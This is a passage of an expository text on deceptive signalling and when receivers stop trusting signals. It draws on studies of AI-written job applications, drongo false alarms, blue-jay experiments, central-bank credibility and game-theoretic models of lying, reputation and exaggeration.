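A work history is harder to fake than a letter, but it does not help honest workers who have yet to build one. In another sample from the same platform, from Galdin and Silbert's *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), 84 per cent of the workers who applied after the release of ChatGPT had not been hired there before, and they sent 21 per cent of the applications.

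Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project, nor in the prices that workers bid and employers paid. They caution that these results cover only the first months, in a market where reviews are unusually easy to see. First-time job seekers and university applicants have less other evidence to show.

### Letters that still vary but no longer inform

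Galdin and Silbert's data run from January 2021 to July 2024 and cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications. They used a language model to score letters on nine questions, giving double weight to the five about whether the letter engaged with the particular job. Letters that a worker had copied almost word for word from an earlier bid scored zero on those five. They also measured effort by timing how long each worker took between opening a job post and bidding.

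Before ChatGPT, workers wrote better letters when they spent longer on them, and hired workers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Workers spent only a minute and a half on average, but the letter still gave employers some evidence of how well a worker would do the job, which they could not see directly. Galdin and Silbert estimate that a letter one standard deviation better was worth as much to a worker as cutting the bid by $25.67 before ChatGPT, and by $14.85 in the period from late March 2024.

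After the release of ChatGPT, the letters' scores became more spread out, with a standard deviation of 4.63 against 2.96 before. Effort still predicted five-star completion, but the letter's score no longer did. That result rests on only 1,659 hires, though this is enough to rule out a link as strong as the earlier one. Among letters written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took more time tended to score lower. An employer could no longer tell from a well-tailored letter whether the worker had studied the job or generated the letter with AI.

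### A simulated market without signals

Galdin and Silbert used a simulation to find out who gains and loses when letters stop being informative. They based it on Michael Spence's 1973 theory of job-market signalling, in which a signal is informative because able workers can produce it more easily. In their version, able workers find it easier to put effort into a letter, so they write better letters on average, and employers learn to prefer those letters. Galdin and Silbert estimated the model from data collected before ChatGPT, then removed letters from it. Without letters, workers had to compete on price, and employers had to judge ability by reputation, country and speed of application.

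The resulting changes in hiring are simulated and do not describe what employers did after ChatGPT arrived. In the table, cost means a worker's cost of taking on the job, which the model infers from their bid and effort.

| Simulated change in hiring rate | All workers | Lowest-cost fifth | Highest-cost fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth by ability | −19% | −14.9% | −24.1% |
| Bottom fifth by ability | +14% | +13.8% | +38.6% |

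Able workers lose their means of standing out, and because they also tend to have higher costs in the model, they fare worse when employers choose by price. The average winning bid falls by 5 per cent, from $108.02 to $102.68. Workers as a group lose 4 per cent of their surplus, the benefit they get from the market after costs, even though they no longer spend time on letters. Employers hire less able people but pay them less, so their surplus barely changes. Total surplus falls by 1 per cent.

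The simulation goes further than the real market did, since employers in 2024 still valued a good letter more than half as much as before. It also depends on how the model defines ability, which Galdin and Silbert infer mainly from the effort that workers put into their applications. The model implies that more than a quarter of workers would pay to be hired. Galdin and Silbert attribute this to the model's omission of the value of building a reputation, which might lead a newcomer to take a job at a loss.

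Reputation looks like a poor substitute for letters in this model, because everything else that employers can see about workers, including their record, explains only about 3 per cent of the variation in ability. This is compatible with the steady hiring that Cui and colleagues observed, since the share of jobs filled in the simulated market falls only from 40.9 to 40.2 per cent. Employers can fill about as many jobs as before while hiring different people. A good record still has some value, since it was associated with five-star completion both before and after ChatGPT.

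### Cheap text without deception

In both studies the cause is text that takes little effort to produce, which need not be deceptive. A skilled programmer who uses the button to describe real experience misleads nobody. The employer still learns less from the letter, because a programmer who never read the job post can now send one just like it. That second letter may be deceptive in the functional sense if it leads the employer to falsely believe the programmer is interested, but neither study counts such letters. The studies show what happens when different senders come to produce the same signal, whatever the reason, and they do not estimate *d*.

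Workers who write their own letters may keep an advantage where recruiters can recognise good human writing. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models mostly improved weaker applicants' letters, but that these applicants got no more interviews because the improvements were in standard passages, which recruiters gave less attention. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they valued strong human-written letters more. The paper still concludes that the models make letters less informative overall.

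Text that is easy to produce could also make a signal more informative. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, show in a theoretical model that giving applicants generative AI can either increase or decrease the mistakes that evaluators make. It might decrease them by evening out a skill that has little to do with the job. If good programmers had been losing work because they wrote awkward English, a tool that fixed everyone's English would leave fewer irrelevant differences to mislead employers.

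## The point at which receivers stop acting on a signal

A receiver's belief in "good" falls gradually as deceivers become more common, but many decisions based on it are all or nothing. A passer-by buys the watch or walks on, and a monkey flees or stays. Receivers should stop responding to a signal once responding no longer benefits them on average, and how much deception that takes depends on what they stand to gain and lose.

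Suppose that a receiver who acts gains 1 if the state is good and loses 3 if it is bad, and that a receiver who does nothing gets 0. If the probability of a good state is *q*, acting yields on average

*q* × 1 − (1 − *q*) × 3 = 4*q* − 3,

which is zero or more only when *q* is at least 3/4. After "good", *q* equals 1/(1 + *d*), which falls to 3/4 when *d* reaches 1/3. The receiver should therefore act on "good" only while deceivers make up no more than a third of senders.

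Counting messages gives the same threshold. Half of all messages are true reports of a good state, each worth 1 to a receiver who acts on it. A share *d*/2 are false reports, each of which loses that receiver 3. The expected gain per message is therefore 0.5 − 1.5*d*, which is 0.5 when everyone is honest, 0.2 when *d* is 0.2, and zero when *d* is 1/3. If half the senders were deceivers, a receiver who still acted on "good" would lose 0.25 per message on average and would do better to ignore the signal.

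This gain falls linearly as *d* rises, whereas the signal's information falls fastest at first. When *d* rises from zero to 0.2, the signal loses 39 per cent of its information but 60 per cent of its value to this receiver.

### Informative signals that receivers ignore

At the threshold, *d* = 1/3, the signal still carries 0.46 bits. As *d* passes 1/3, the probability of a good state after "good" falls only slightly, from just above 3/4 to just below it, but the receiver stops acting because that probability is now too low to justify the risk. If half the senders are deceivers, "good" still raises the probability of a good state from 1/2 to 2/3.

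A receiver with different stakes could still use the signal. Someone who gains 1 from a true "good" and loses 1 from a false one should act on the word whenever *d* is below 1. Someone who gains 3 and loses 1 would act even without a message, so the useful message is mainly "bad", which is always true and saves this receiver a loss of 1. The signal is worth 0.5 × (1 − *d*) per message to this receiver, or 0.25 when half the senders deceive, although the original receiver would get nothing from it.

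A receiver who ignores a signal may still believe much of it, as the capuchins at the banana platforms may have done.

### When a missed danger costs more than a false alarm

In general, if a receiver gains *G* by acting on a true signal and loses *L* by acting on a false one, it should tolerate up to *G*/*L* false signals for each true one. The receiver in the running example tolerates up to one false "good" for every three true ones. Animals listening for predators can tolerate a much higher proportion of false signals.

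Suppose an animal loses 20 units more by ignoring a true alarm than by fleeing from it, and loses 1 unit, in feeding time, by fleeing from a false one. If one alarm in 21 is true, an animal that flees from all 21 loses 20 units to needless flights, and one that ignores them all loses 20 units to the predator it missed. The animal therefore does better to ignore the alarms only when more than 20 in 21 are false.

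A listener that tolerates this many false alarms may still tolerate only a low rate of false calling when predators are rare. If a predator is present on only one occasion in 1,001, false alarms on 2 per cent of the other occasions are enough to produce 20 for every true one.

According to Cunha and Griesser, many species have deceptive warning calls because ignoring a warning is so risky. Their Siberian jays faced about 50 false calls for every hawk, so fleeing from all the neighbours' calls would have been worthwhile only if missing a hawk did more harm than 50 needless flights. If it did less harm than that, ignoring many of those calls makes sense.

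### Fork-tailed drongos

The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, gets part of its food by giving false alarms to animals that also depend on its true ones. Flower, Gribble and Ridley (2014), in *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird*, studied 64 drongos in the Kalahari Desert, identified by coloured leg rings. The drongos spent more than a quarter of their time following other species, including meerkats and pied babblers, a group-foraging bird. When a drongo sees a predator approaching, it gives an alarm and the babblers flee to cover. With a drongo on watch, babblers can spend less time looking out and find more food.

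When a babbler finds a large food item, the drongo may call with no predator in sight, then take the food the babbler leaves behind. Theft provides 23 per cent of the drongos' food by weight. The babblers gain better protection from predators by listening to drongos, but as Turner and colleagues put it, they have to tolerate the false alarms.

Babblers can keep responding to drongo alarms even though some are false, because a babbler that flees for nothing loses a meal, while one that ignores a true alarm may lose its life. Estimating how close babblers are to ignoring drongo alarms would require knowing both the share of alarms that are false and the risk a babbler runs by staying put. Flower and colleagues instead measured how the babblers' response changed with the calls they heard.

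In one experiment, the researchers gave food to 22 babblers, played each bird three alarms 20 minutes apart, and timed how long it took to start foraging again. When all three alarms were the same type, the response became shorter. When the third was a different type, the response stayed about as long as before. This happened whether the calls changed from the drongo's own alarm to its imitation of a starling's or the other way round.

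The babblers therefore discounted a type of call rather than the drongo as a whole. They may have learned that the call was unreliable, or become used to the sound, since none of the recordings came with a real predator. Either way, the drongo has many other calls to use. Individual drongos have 9 to 32 alarm types, and Flower and colleagues counted 51 across the population, 45 of which imitate other species. Drongos used at least one imitation in 69 per cent of their false alarms.

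The imitations also work better than the drongo's own alarm. In another experiment, 20 babblers took longer to resume foraging after a drongo's imitation of a starling or a babbler than after a drongo-specific alarm. They responded no more strongly to the imitation of their own species than to that of the starling. Flower and colleagues suggest that starlings may be reliable callers. If so, a babbler that tracked how often starling alarms were true would count the starlings' genuine alarms along with the drongo's false ones. The false alarms would then make up a smaller share of the total and be less likely to reach the threshold at which the babbler stops responding.

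Drongos in the wild seem to take advantage of this. In 151 repeated attempts to steal from the same target, they changed their alarm type 74 per cent of the time, and they were more likely to change after a failed attempt. They were also more likely to succeed when they changed the call after a failure. That last result rests on 60 attempts and only just reached statistical significance, and the drongos themselves chose when to switch. The playbacks are better evidence that changing the call keeps the deception working.

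Babblers judge each call separately, which leaves them open to the drongo's deception, but the drongo's advantage may not last. Flower and colleagues note that targets might eventually grow used to a drongo's whole repertoire. Animals that recognised individual drongos could also discount all of a drongo's calls after one false one, much as vervet monkeys that had stopped responding to a monkey's wrr calls also discounted that monkey's chutter calls.

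### Blue jays and the signal they could do without

Drongos change their calls when receivers ignore them, which complicates any test of when receivers stop listening. In *What makes information valuable*, McLinn and Stephens (2006) removed this problem by controlling the signal themselves. In each trial, a captive blue jay chose between two stimuli, one of which led to food. A third stimulus, the signal, indicated which one, but it was sometimes wrong. The researchers varied how often the signal was right and how often each option led to food overall, testing the two factors in combination.

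Their model predicts that a jay should follow the signal when the signal's reliability exceeds the certainty of the environment. Suppose the first option is correct in 80 per cent of trials and the signal is right in 70 per cent, whichever option is correct. A jay that always picks the first option gets food 80 per cent of the time, and one that follows the signal gets it only 70 per cent of the time. The signal still carries information. When it points to the second option, the probability that this option is correct rises from 0.20 to 0.37, but the first option remains the better choice. If each option were correct half the time, the same signal would raise the jay's success rate from 50 to 70 per cent.

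The jays behaved roughly as the model predicted. They used the signal when it was reliable and the environment uncertain, and ignored it when it was unreliable and the environment predictable. But they were biased towards ignoring it, sometimes even when it could have helped them. They also ignored it when following it would have brought the same reward as choosing the usual option, which was not a mistake because they lost nothing.

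A second experiment, in McLinn and Stephens (2010), *An experimental analysis of receiver economics*, added a cost for seeing the signal. The jays pecked one of two keys for food and could choose to see a signal about which key was correct. They used the signal most when the correct key was hard to guess, the signal was reliable and the cost was low. A change in any one of these conditions could make them stop using it altogether.

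The effects of signal accuracy and environmental uncertainty do not simply add up. If a signal is right 90 per cent of the time and each key is correct in half the trials, seeing the signal raises a jay's chance of food by 40 percentage points, so the jay should be willing to give up as much as 0.4 of a food reward to see it. If one key is correct in 90 per cent of trials, the same signal adds nothing, so the jay should give up nothing to see it. Improving the signal's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent would therefore help the jay only in the first environment.

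McLinn and Stephens again found that the jays relied too much on what they already knew, especially in intermediate conditions. If other receivers share this bias, they may stop acting on "good" before deceivers reach a third of senders. The experiments are only indirect evidence of that, because an experimenter set the errors and no sender gained from fooling the jays. The first experiment also did not test how receivers respond when one kind of error is much worse than the other, because a jay missed the same meal whichever way it chose wrongly.

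### Deceivers who choose how often to lie

So far, deceivers have said "good" whatever the state. A deceiver who benefits only when receivers act might lie less often, since receivers could stop acting on "good" if lies were too common. Suppose more than a third of senders are willing to lie and each decides how often to do so. The receiver's decision depends on how often senders say "good" in a bad state, so *d* can stand for that frequency.

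If senders lose nothing by lying, receivers never act on "good". If receivers acted on it even occasionally, every willing liar would gain by lying in every bad state, *d* would rise above 1/3, and receivers would do better not to act. The liars would all be better off if they could agree to lie less and keep *d* at 1/3, but each would gain by breaking the agreement. "Good" remains informative because honest senders still report truthfully, but receivers don't act on it even when it comes from an honest sender.

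Now suppose that each lie costs the sender *k*, perhaps in fines or effort, and that a successful lie pays *g*, which is more than *k*. If receivers act on "good" more than a fraction *k*/*g* of the time, lying pays on average, so all the willing liars lie and receivers should stop acting. If receivers act less often than that, lying does not pay, so nobody lies and receivers should always act. Neither side can gain by changing only when both of the following hold:

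- false signals are exactly frequent enough to put receivers at the threshold, so *d* is 1/3;
- receivers act on "good" a fraction *k*/*g* of the time.

For example, if half of all senders are willing to lie, those senders lie in two-thirds of bad states. If lying lowers a sender's payoff by 1 and a successful lie raises it by 4, receivers act on "good" a quarter of the time, so the average gain from a lie is 4 × 1/4 = 1, which only offsets the loss. Receivers also gain nothing on average, because at the threshold acting on the message is worth no more than ignoring it. Honest senders with good news persuade receivers only a quarter of the time.

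Raising the fine for a lie from 1 to 2 makes receivers act on "good" half the time instead of a quarter. This helps honest senders, but lying remains as common as before, with *d* still at 1/3. Lying stops only when the fine exceeds the gain from a successful lie. By contrast, if receivers lost 6 instead of 3 by acting on a false "good", *d* would fall to 1/6, because they would tolerate fewer false signals.

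The share of senders willing to lie also matters. While it is below a third, receivers do best to act on good news every time, even if all these senders lie in every bad state. By the time the share passes a third, receivers' average gain has already shrunk to zero, but honest senders suffer a sudden loss. In the example, the chance that receivers act on honest senders' good news drops from 1 to 1/4.

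Biologists have found a similar balance in the Sir Philip Sidney game, which John Maynard Smith devised to study begging. A child is either needy or healthy and can send a costly signal, and a parent decides whether to give it a resource. If the signal costs enough, only needy children find it worth sending. If it costs less, healthy children are tempted to send it too. A hybrid equilibrium can then arise, in which needy children always signal, healthy children sometimes do, and parents only sometimes respond to the signal (Kane and Zollman 2015, *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*).

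Kane and Zollman simulated evolution in 1,000 random versions of the game, each from 1,000 random starting populations. Strategies spread when they did better than average. Partly honest signalling evolved much more often than complete honesty did in a matching set of games where signalling caused senders a large loss. As the sender's loss from signalling approached zero, the hybrid equilibrium moved towards the one in which parents never give, just as *k*/*g* approaches zero when the loss from lying does. Populations near the hybrid equilibrium can also circle around it, with begging and giving rising and falling in turn. The equilibrium may therefore describe the average over a cycle, rather than levels at which begging and giving settle.

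Experiments give this some support. *Communication without common interest* (2020) tested the prediction using methods from experimental economics and found that partial communication can occur even when signals cost too little to align the two sides' interests. In a 2014 signalling experiment with trained blue jays, Polnaszek and Stephens concluded that costs enforce honesty.

### A central bank under pressure

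In these examples, honest senders always report exactly what they see. An institution can instead decide in advance how much its honest reports will reveal, and it may adjust that amount as its audience becomes more suspicious. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies this with the example of a head of state who wants a foreign firm to invest as much as possible. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad, and the firm can make a large investment of 2, a small one of 1, or none.

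| Investment | Profit if the economy is good | Profit if the economy is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Large (2) | 1 | −1 |
| Small (1) | 3/4 | −1/4 |
| None (0) | 0 | 0 |

The firm prefers the large investment when the probability of a good economy is at least 3/4, an investment of 1 when it is between 1/4 and 3/4, and no investment when it is 1/4 or less. The leader asks the central bank for a report and publicly announces how the bank will produce it. With some probability the bank is independent and follows the announced method. Otherwise the leader secretly chooses the message, and the firm cannot tell which has happened. Lipnowski and colleagues call the probability that the bank is independent its credibility, a narrower meaning than the usual one.

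If the bank is certain to be independent, the leader does best with an imprecise report that is right three times in four. A favourable report then raises the firm's probability of a good economy to 3/4, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 1/4. The firm is indifferent between two investment levels at each of these probabilities, and the model assumes that it then chooses the one the leader prefers. It therefore invests 2 after a favourable report and 1 after an unfavourable one, an average of 3/2. If the bank always told the truth, the average would be 1, since the firm would invest 2 half the time and nothing otherwise.

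At a credibility of 2/3, good news from the same blurred report raises the probability of a good economy only to 5/8, because the leader sends good news whenever she can interfere. The firm then invests 1. The leader's best response is to make the official report completely accurate, so that false good news comes only from interference, which occurs in a third of bad states. This is the running example with *d* at 1/3, and a favourable report again raises the probability to 3/4. The firm invests 2 after good news, which it hears two-thirds of the time, and nothing after bad news, so its average investment is 4/3.

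When credibility is slightly below 2/3, even a fully accurate official report cannot make good news persuasive enough to raise investment above 1. With a credibility of 0.65, for example, the probability after a favourable report is 0.74, and the firm would invest only 1. After an unfavourable report it would invest nothing, so the leader does better by telling it nothing, which guarantees an investment of 1. Average investment therefore drops abruptly from 4/3 to 1.

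| Bank's credibility | Average investment | Firm's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Just below 2/3 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The last column shows that the firm's profit rises as credibility falls from 0.75 to 2/3, a result Lipnowski and colleagues call productive mistrust. A fully credible bank leaves the firm no better off than it would be without a report, because the leader releases just enough bad news to make the good news convincing. A less credible bank has to admit more often that the economy is bad before the firm will believe that it is good, which saves the firm from some bad investments. Below 2/3 this benefit disappears, because the leader no longer gains anything by informing the firm.

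The firm benefits only because it has a middle option. If it could only invest or not, and had the same stakes as the receiver in the running example, a fully credible leader would have the bank say "good" in every good state and a third of bad states. A "good" report would leave the firm only just willing to invest, so the firm would gain nothing from the reports. As the leader's credibility fell, she would put fewer false "good" reports in the official version to offset those she sent by interfering. The total would stay at a third, and the firm would gain nothing at any level of credibility.

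Lipnowski and colleagues show that a sudden loss of influence is possible for some prior and some level of credibility whenever there is a state the sender would prefer the receiver not to know. They also show that such a loss rarely begins at full credibility, so a slight doubt about an institution usually does it little harm. In the example, the leader loses nothing until the bank's credibility falls below 3/4.

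The sharp drop at 2/3 also depends on there being a single firm, whose payoffs and beliefs the leader knows exactly. Receivers with different stakes would stop acting at different points. Suppose each receiver gains 1 from acting on a true "good", and receivers' losses from acting on a false one are uniformly distributed between 1 and 5. All of them would act when *d* is 0.2 or less, half would still act at 1/3, and a quarter would at 1/2.

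## How senders respond to being discounted

Discounting changes what senders gain from a signal, so they change what they say. An honest sender whose plain report no longer persuades may exaggerate, work to build a good record, or give up reporting. Deceivers adapt too, sometimes by telling the truth for a while.

### Exaggeration that receivers expect

Suppose a seller knows a product's quality on a scale from 0 to 100 and tells a buyer a number. The buyer wants to estimate the quality exactly, while the seller wants the estimate to be 10 points too high. If lying had no cost, this would be Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk game. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a cost that rises with the size of the lie. This cost may come from audits, the effort of falsifying evidence or a dislike of lying.

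If buyers took every number at face value, sellers would overstate a little, because the penalty for a small lie is close to zero. Buyers who expect this subtract something from every claim. Suppose the seller's loss is the square of the gap between the buyer's estimate and the estimate the seller wants, plus the square of the gap between the claim and the truth. In Kartik's solution, sellers in the middle of the scale then overstate by about 10 points, and buyers subtract 10. The table shows the choices open to a seller whose product is worth 50 and who wants the buyer to think it is worth 60.

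| Claim | Buyer's estimate | Loss from the estimate | Loss from lying | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 55 | 45 | 225 | 25 | 250 |
| 60 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 65 | 55 | 25 | 225 | 250 |
| 70 | 60 | 0 | 400 | 400 |

The seller does best to claim 60, and the buyer correctly concludes that the product is worth 50. Nobody is misled, but the seller bears the burden of lying just to keep the buyer from undervaluing the product. Both sides would do at least as well if sellers stated the true value and buyers believed them. No seller can bring that about alone, because buyers would take a truthful claim of 50 to mean 40.

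Buyers can undo this inflation only while sellers have higher numbers left to claim. In this example, a seller whose product is worth 85 claims about 95, but every seller whose product is worth more than about 86 claims 100. A buyer who hears 100 knows only that the quality is between about 86 and 100, so the best estimate is 93. A seller at the boundary is indifferent between claiming 96, which brings an estimate of 86, and claiming 100, which is a bigger lie but brings an estimate closer to the seller's ideal.

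Sellers inflate less near the bottom of the scale. The seller of a worthless product tells the truth, because there is no worse product to stand apart from, and the seller of a product worth 11 claims 20. Doubling the cost of lying would halve the usual inflation to about 5 points and raise the boundary for claiming 100 to about 93. Some crowding would remain at any finite cost. As the cost of lying approaches zero, claims crowd towards the top of the scale and buyers learn little or nothing from them.

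Kartik's model also explains why the referees described earlier might all add a point to their grades. A referee who didn't would hurt the candidate, because employers would subtract the point anyway.

Saying less doesn't solve the honest sender's problem either. Kartik extends the model to let senders stay silent or give a range, assuming every sender wants to seem as good as possible. He constructs equilibria in which receivers treat silence as a sign of the lowest quality and "between 60 and 80" as a claim of exactly 60.

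Kartik gives the example of stock analysts, who tend to inflate their recommendations when their firm has an underwriting relationship with the company. Senders in laboratory experiments also exaggerate, and they usually convey more information than cheap-talk theory predicts. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* tested whether the restricted messages in most experiments, often just numbers, led people to exaggerate. Both the exaggeration and the extra information persisted when participants wrote free text.

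### When deceiving costs more than lying

In Kartik's model a lie lowers the sender's payoff by the same amount whether or not anyone believes it. Eilat and Neeman (2023), in *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, argue that a lie should lower her payoff only if it changes a belief. Someone who leaves the dentist saying she had the best time of her life is lying, but she deceives nobody. In their model, the sender's payoff therefore falls when she departs from what receivers expect her to say in a given situation, in proportion to how far this shifts their belief.

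In one example, the state is good with probability 1/3. The receiver acts only if the message raises that probability to at least 1/2, and the sender gains 1 whenever the receiver acts. If deceiving carries no penalty, the sender will always say whatever makes the receiver act, so the receiver ignores her and never acts.

Now suppose that shifting the receiver's belief in a good state from 0 to 1 lowers the sender's payoff by 1. If she normally tells the truth, the receiver assigns a good state probability 1 after hearing "good" and 0 after hearing "bad". Saying "good" in a bad state would gain her 1 and lose her 1, so she has no reason to do it. The receiver can believe her and acts a third of the time.

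The cost also determines how much false good news she can mix in. For her "bad" reports to be credible, the cost of passing off bad news as good must be at least 1. If distorting beliefs costs more, a smaller gap between "good" and "bad" is enough to deter her.

| Cost of shifting belief from 0 to 1 | Bad states she reports as "good" | P(good given "good") | How often the receiver acts |
|---|---|---|---|
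| 1 | None | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1.5 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 or more | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

A sender with a higher cost of deception can thus send more false good news, because receivers already allow for the false reports she usually sends and the cost keeps her from adding more. Receivers learn most in the first row. In the last row they gain nothing from listening, since "good" leaves them only just willing to act. If the cost is below 1, no message can make the receiver act with certainty, because the sender would send it in every state.

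### Earning belief and spending it

Many senders have no such scruples, but they may want receivers to believe them again. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a receiver who does not know whether the sender is a friend or an enemy. A sender becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, so even an enemy has a reason to tell the truth. An enemy lies when one deception would gain him more than staying credible would, which is likely when the stakes are unusually high.

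Receivers benefit while an enemy is still posing as a friend, because his reports are accurate. But if enemies always told the truth on small matters, those reports would not help receivers tell enemies from friends.

Receivers may instead be unsure how much a sender dislikes lying. In *Repeated communication with private lying costs*, Pei (2023) studies a patient sender who meets a new receiver each time, and each receiver can see all past reports and how they turned out. Suppose again that one state in three is good and that receivers act on a report of "good" when it is at least as likely to be true as false. If receivers knew that the sender's dislike of lying was too weak to stop him, he could do no better on average than by always telling the truth, which would lead receivers to act on a third of his reports.

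If receivers don't know how much a sender minds lying, he can do better by behaving like someone who minds it more. Pei shows that even when every type of sender would rather mislead a trusting receiver, a patient one may do almost as well as if he could bind himself to a fixed rate of lying. In this example, he would falsely say "good" in half of bad states, and receivers would act two-thirds of the time. He can come this close only if receivers think it possible that his dislike of lying is almost strong enough to keep him honest. This is the best equilibrium for the sender, and others may be much worse for him.

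### What one false report reveals

How quickly a sender loses a reputation for honesty depends on whether honest senders also make mistakes. Suppose a fifth of senders are opportunists, who report half of their bad news as good and otherwise report what they see. The others always report what they see. If no one makes mistakes, a single false "good" reveals that a sender is an opportunist, as in the running example.

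If every sender misreads the state one time in ten, an honest sender says "good" in a bad state 10 per cent of the time. An opportunist says it 55 per cent of the time, because it misreads the state 10 per cent of the time and lies in half of the remaining 90 per cent. A false "good" therefore multiplies the odds that the sender is an opportunist by 5.5. Odds of 1 to 4 become 5.5 to 4, a probability of 0.58. An opportunist says "bad" half as often as an honest sender does, so each "bad" halves the odds.

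| What the receiver has seen | P(opportunist) if nobody makes mistakes | P(opportunist) if one reading in ten is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A false "good" | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Then one true "bad" | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Then a second | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Then a third | 1.00 | 0.15 |

When honest mistakes are possible, a sender who makes one false report and then three accurate reports of bad news ends up more trusted than before the false report. An opportunist can then lie again, as Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque concluded in 1992 when they extended Sobel's model to people with privileged but imperfect information about financial markets. Because a wrong forecast might be an honest mistake, insiders and market gurus can manipulate prices repeatedly without receivers ever being certain that they are dishonest.

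An honest sender who mistakes a bad state for a good one loses as much credibility as an opportunist who lies about it. Receivers may therefore need to judge both honesty and ability. *The Confidence Game* (2026), a model of people delegating to AI systems, has senders who differ in both. In the example here, the direction of a sender's errors helps to distinguish dishonesty from low ability, because a sender who merely misreads the state errs in both directions, while an opportunist's errors are mostly false good news.

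### Receivers with a reputation for checking

A receiver who can investigate a sender also has a reputation to protect. *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) models a sender who may be someone who never deceives and a receiver who may be someone who always checks. The sender can see whether the receiver checks, but the receiver can learn whether the sender deceived only by checking, which costs money.

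Suppose a receiver thinks a sender is equally likely to be always honest or to deceive half the time. If the receiver checks a message and finds it true, the probability that the sender is always honest rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A second such check raises it to 4/5. If the receiver trusts the sender without checking, the probability stays the same, because the receiver doesn't learn whether the message was true. Trusting even once also proves that the receiver is not the type who always checks.

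Lukyanov finds an equilibrium in which receivers check only senders whose reputation for honesty is low enough, and senders deceive only when they think the receiver is unlikely to be vigilant. Checks become rarer as a sender's record improves. Receivers check senders across a wider range of reputations when deception offers larger gains, and across a narrower range when checking costs more. A temporary punishment can deter deception as effectively as ending the relationship. Lukyanov proposes these patterns as predictions about audits and certification but does not test them on data.

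Trust can also be modelled without hidden types. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) treats trust as a quantity that the sender raises or lowers by choosing what to report. The paper cites another model in which trust across a population rises and falls in cycles.

### When wanting to look honest leads to false reports

In the example with opportunists, any "bad" report halves the odds that its sender is an opportunist, even if the report is wrong. A true "good" report raises those odds by about 6 per cent, because opportunists say "good" more often than honest senders do. An honest sender who wants receivers to listen in future therefore has some reason to say "bad" after seeing a good state.

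Stephen Morris analysed this problem in *Political Correctness* (2001). An adviser wants the same outcome as a decision-maker, who suspects that she may be biased towards one option. One of his examples is a social scientist who concludes that affirmative action is a poor way to tackle racism. She may keep this to herself because a racist adviser would say the same thing. If an adviser cares enough about her reputation, her advice conveys no information. In Morris's repeated version, this can happen even when she wants a good reputation only so that her honest advice will count later.

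If honest senders began to say "bad" half the time when they saw a good state, a "good" that proved true would roughly double the odds that its sender was an opportunist. Honest senders would then have even more reason to avoid saying "good", and receivers could no longer fully rely on "bad" either.

A wish to look well informed can have a similar effect. Suppose that nine states in ten are good and that a forecaster's private information is right 80 per cent of the time. Even after seeing evidence of a bad state, the forecaster should put its probability at only 0.31, so a forecaster who mainly wants to be proved right will say "good". In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani report an experiment that rewarded reporters for seeming well informed. Reporters were more truthful when the state was more uncertain, and when evaluators assumed that reporters always told the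 truth. Theory predicts both results, but the experiment also produced some behaviour that the standard theory does not.

### Honest senders who stop reporting

Reporting often takes time or money, so it may stop being worthwhile if receivers seldom act. Suppose that reporting good news lowers a sender's payoff by 0.3, and that the payoff rises by 1 if the receiver acts on the report. If receivers act only a quarter of the time, as in an earlier example, an honest sender loses 0.05 on average by reporting and does better to stay quiet.

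Each honest sender who leaves makes the remaining signals less reliable. If 20 of 100 senders are deceivers and half of the honest ones stop reporting, deceivers make up 20 of the remaining 60, or a third. At that share, the receiver who loses 3 by acting on a false "good" is indifferent between acting and not acting. If one more honest sender leaves, that receiver should stop acting, and then none of the remaining honest senders has a reason to report. In 1970, George Akerlof described a similar spiral in the used car market. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones offer an average price, so the owners of good cars withdraw them, which lowers the average price further.

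If honest senders stop reporting good news but still report bad news, "bad" remains reliable, but their silence becomes ambiguous. An honest sender may be silent because a report did not seem worth sending, and receivers who expect good news to be reported may take the silence for bad news.

### Repeated play in the laboratory

Reputation theory suggests that senders should tell the truth more often when they will meet the same receiver again. Wilson and Vespa (2020) tested this experimentally in *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*. In each round, the state was equally likely to be good or bad. The sender saw the state and sent the message "Invest" or "Don't", and the receiver then chose full, partial or no investment. After each round there was a 3/4 chance of another, so a pair played three more rounds on average.

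The sender earned 1 from full investment, 1/3 from partial investment and 0 from no investment, whatever the state. The receiver earned 1 from full investment in a good state and 0 in a bad one, 2/3 from partial investment in either state, and 1 from no investment in a bad state. A receiver should therefore choose full investment only when the probability of a good state is at least 2/3. Without information, that probability is 1/2, so partial investment is best.

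Most treatments were variants of a basic one, called Partners, in which the same two people played together for the whole game. In one variant, senders chose their message for each state in advance, and receivers saw the whole plan after the round. Another allowed money transfers, and a third let the pair chat. The figures below, from Wilson and Vespa's *Online Appendix* (2019), cover the last eight games of each treatment, when participants had had time to learn. The last row shows what would happen if senders always told the truth and receivers made full use of their messages.

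| Treatment | Truth told in a bad state | "Invest" was true | Full investment after "Invest" | Full investment in a good state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | 26% | 57% | 25% | 28% |
| Sender's plan visible | 32% | 59% | 30% | 35% |
| Transfers | 57% | 69% | 47% | 52% |
| Chat | 80% | 83% | 83% | 86% |
| Full information | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

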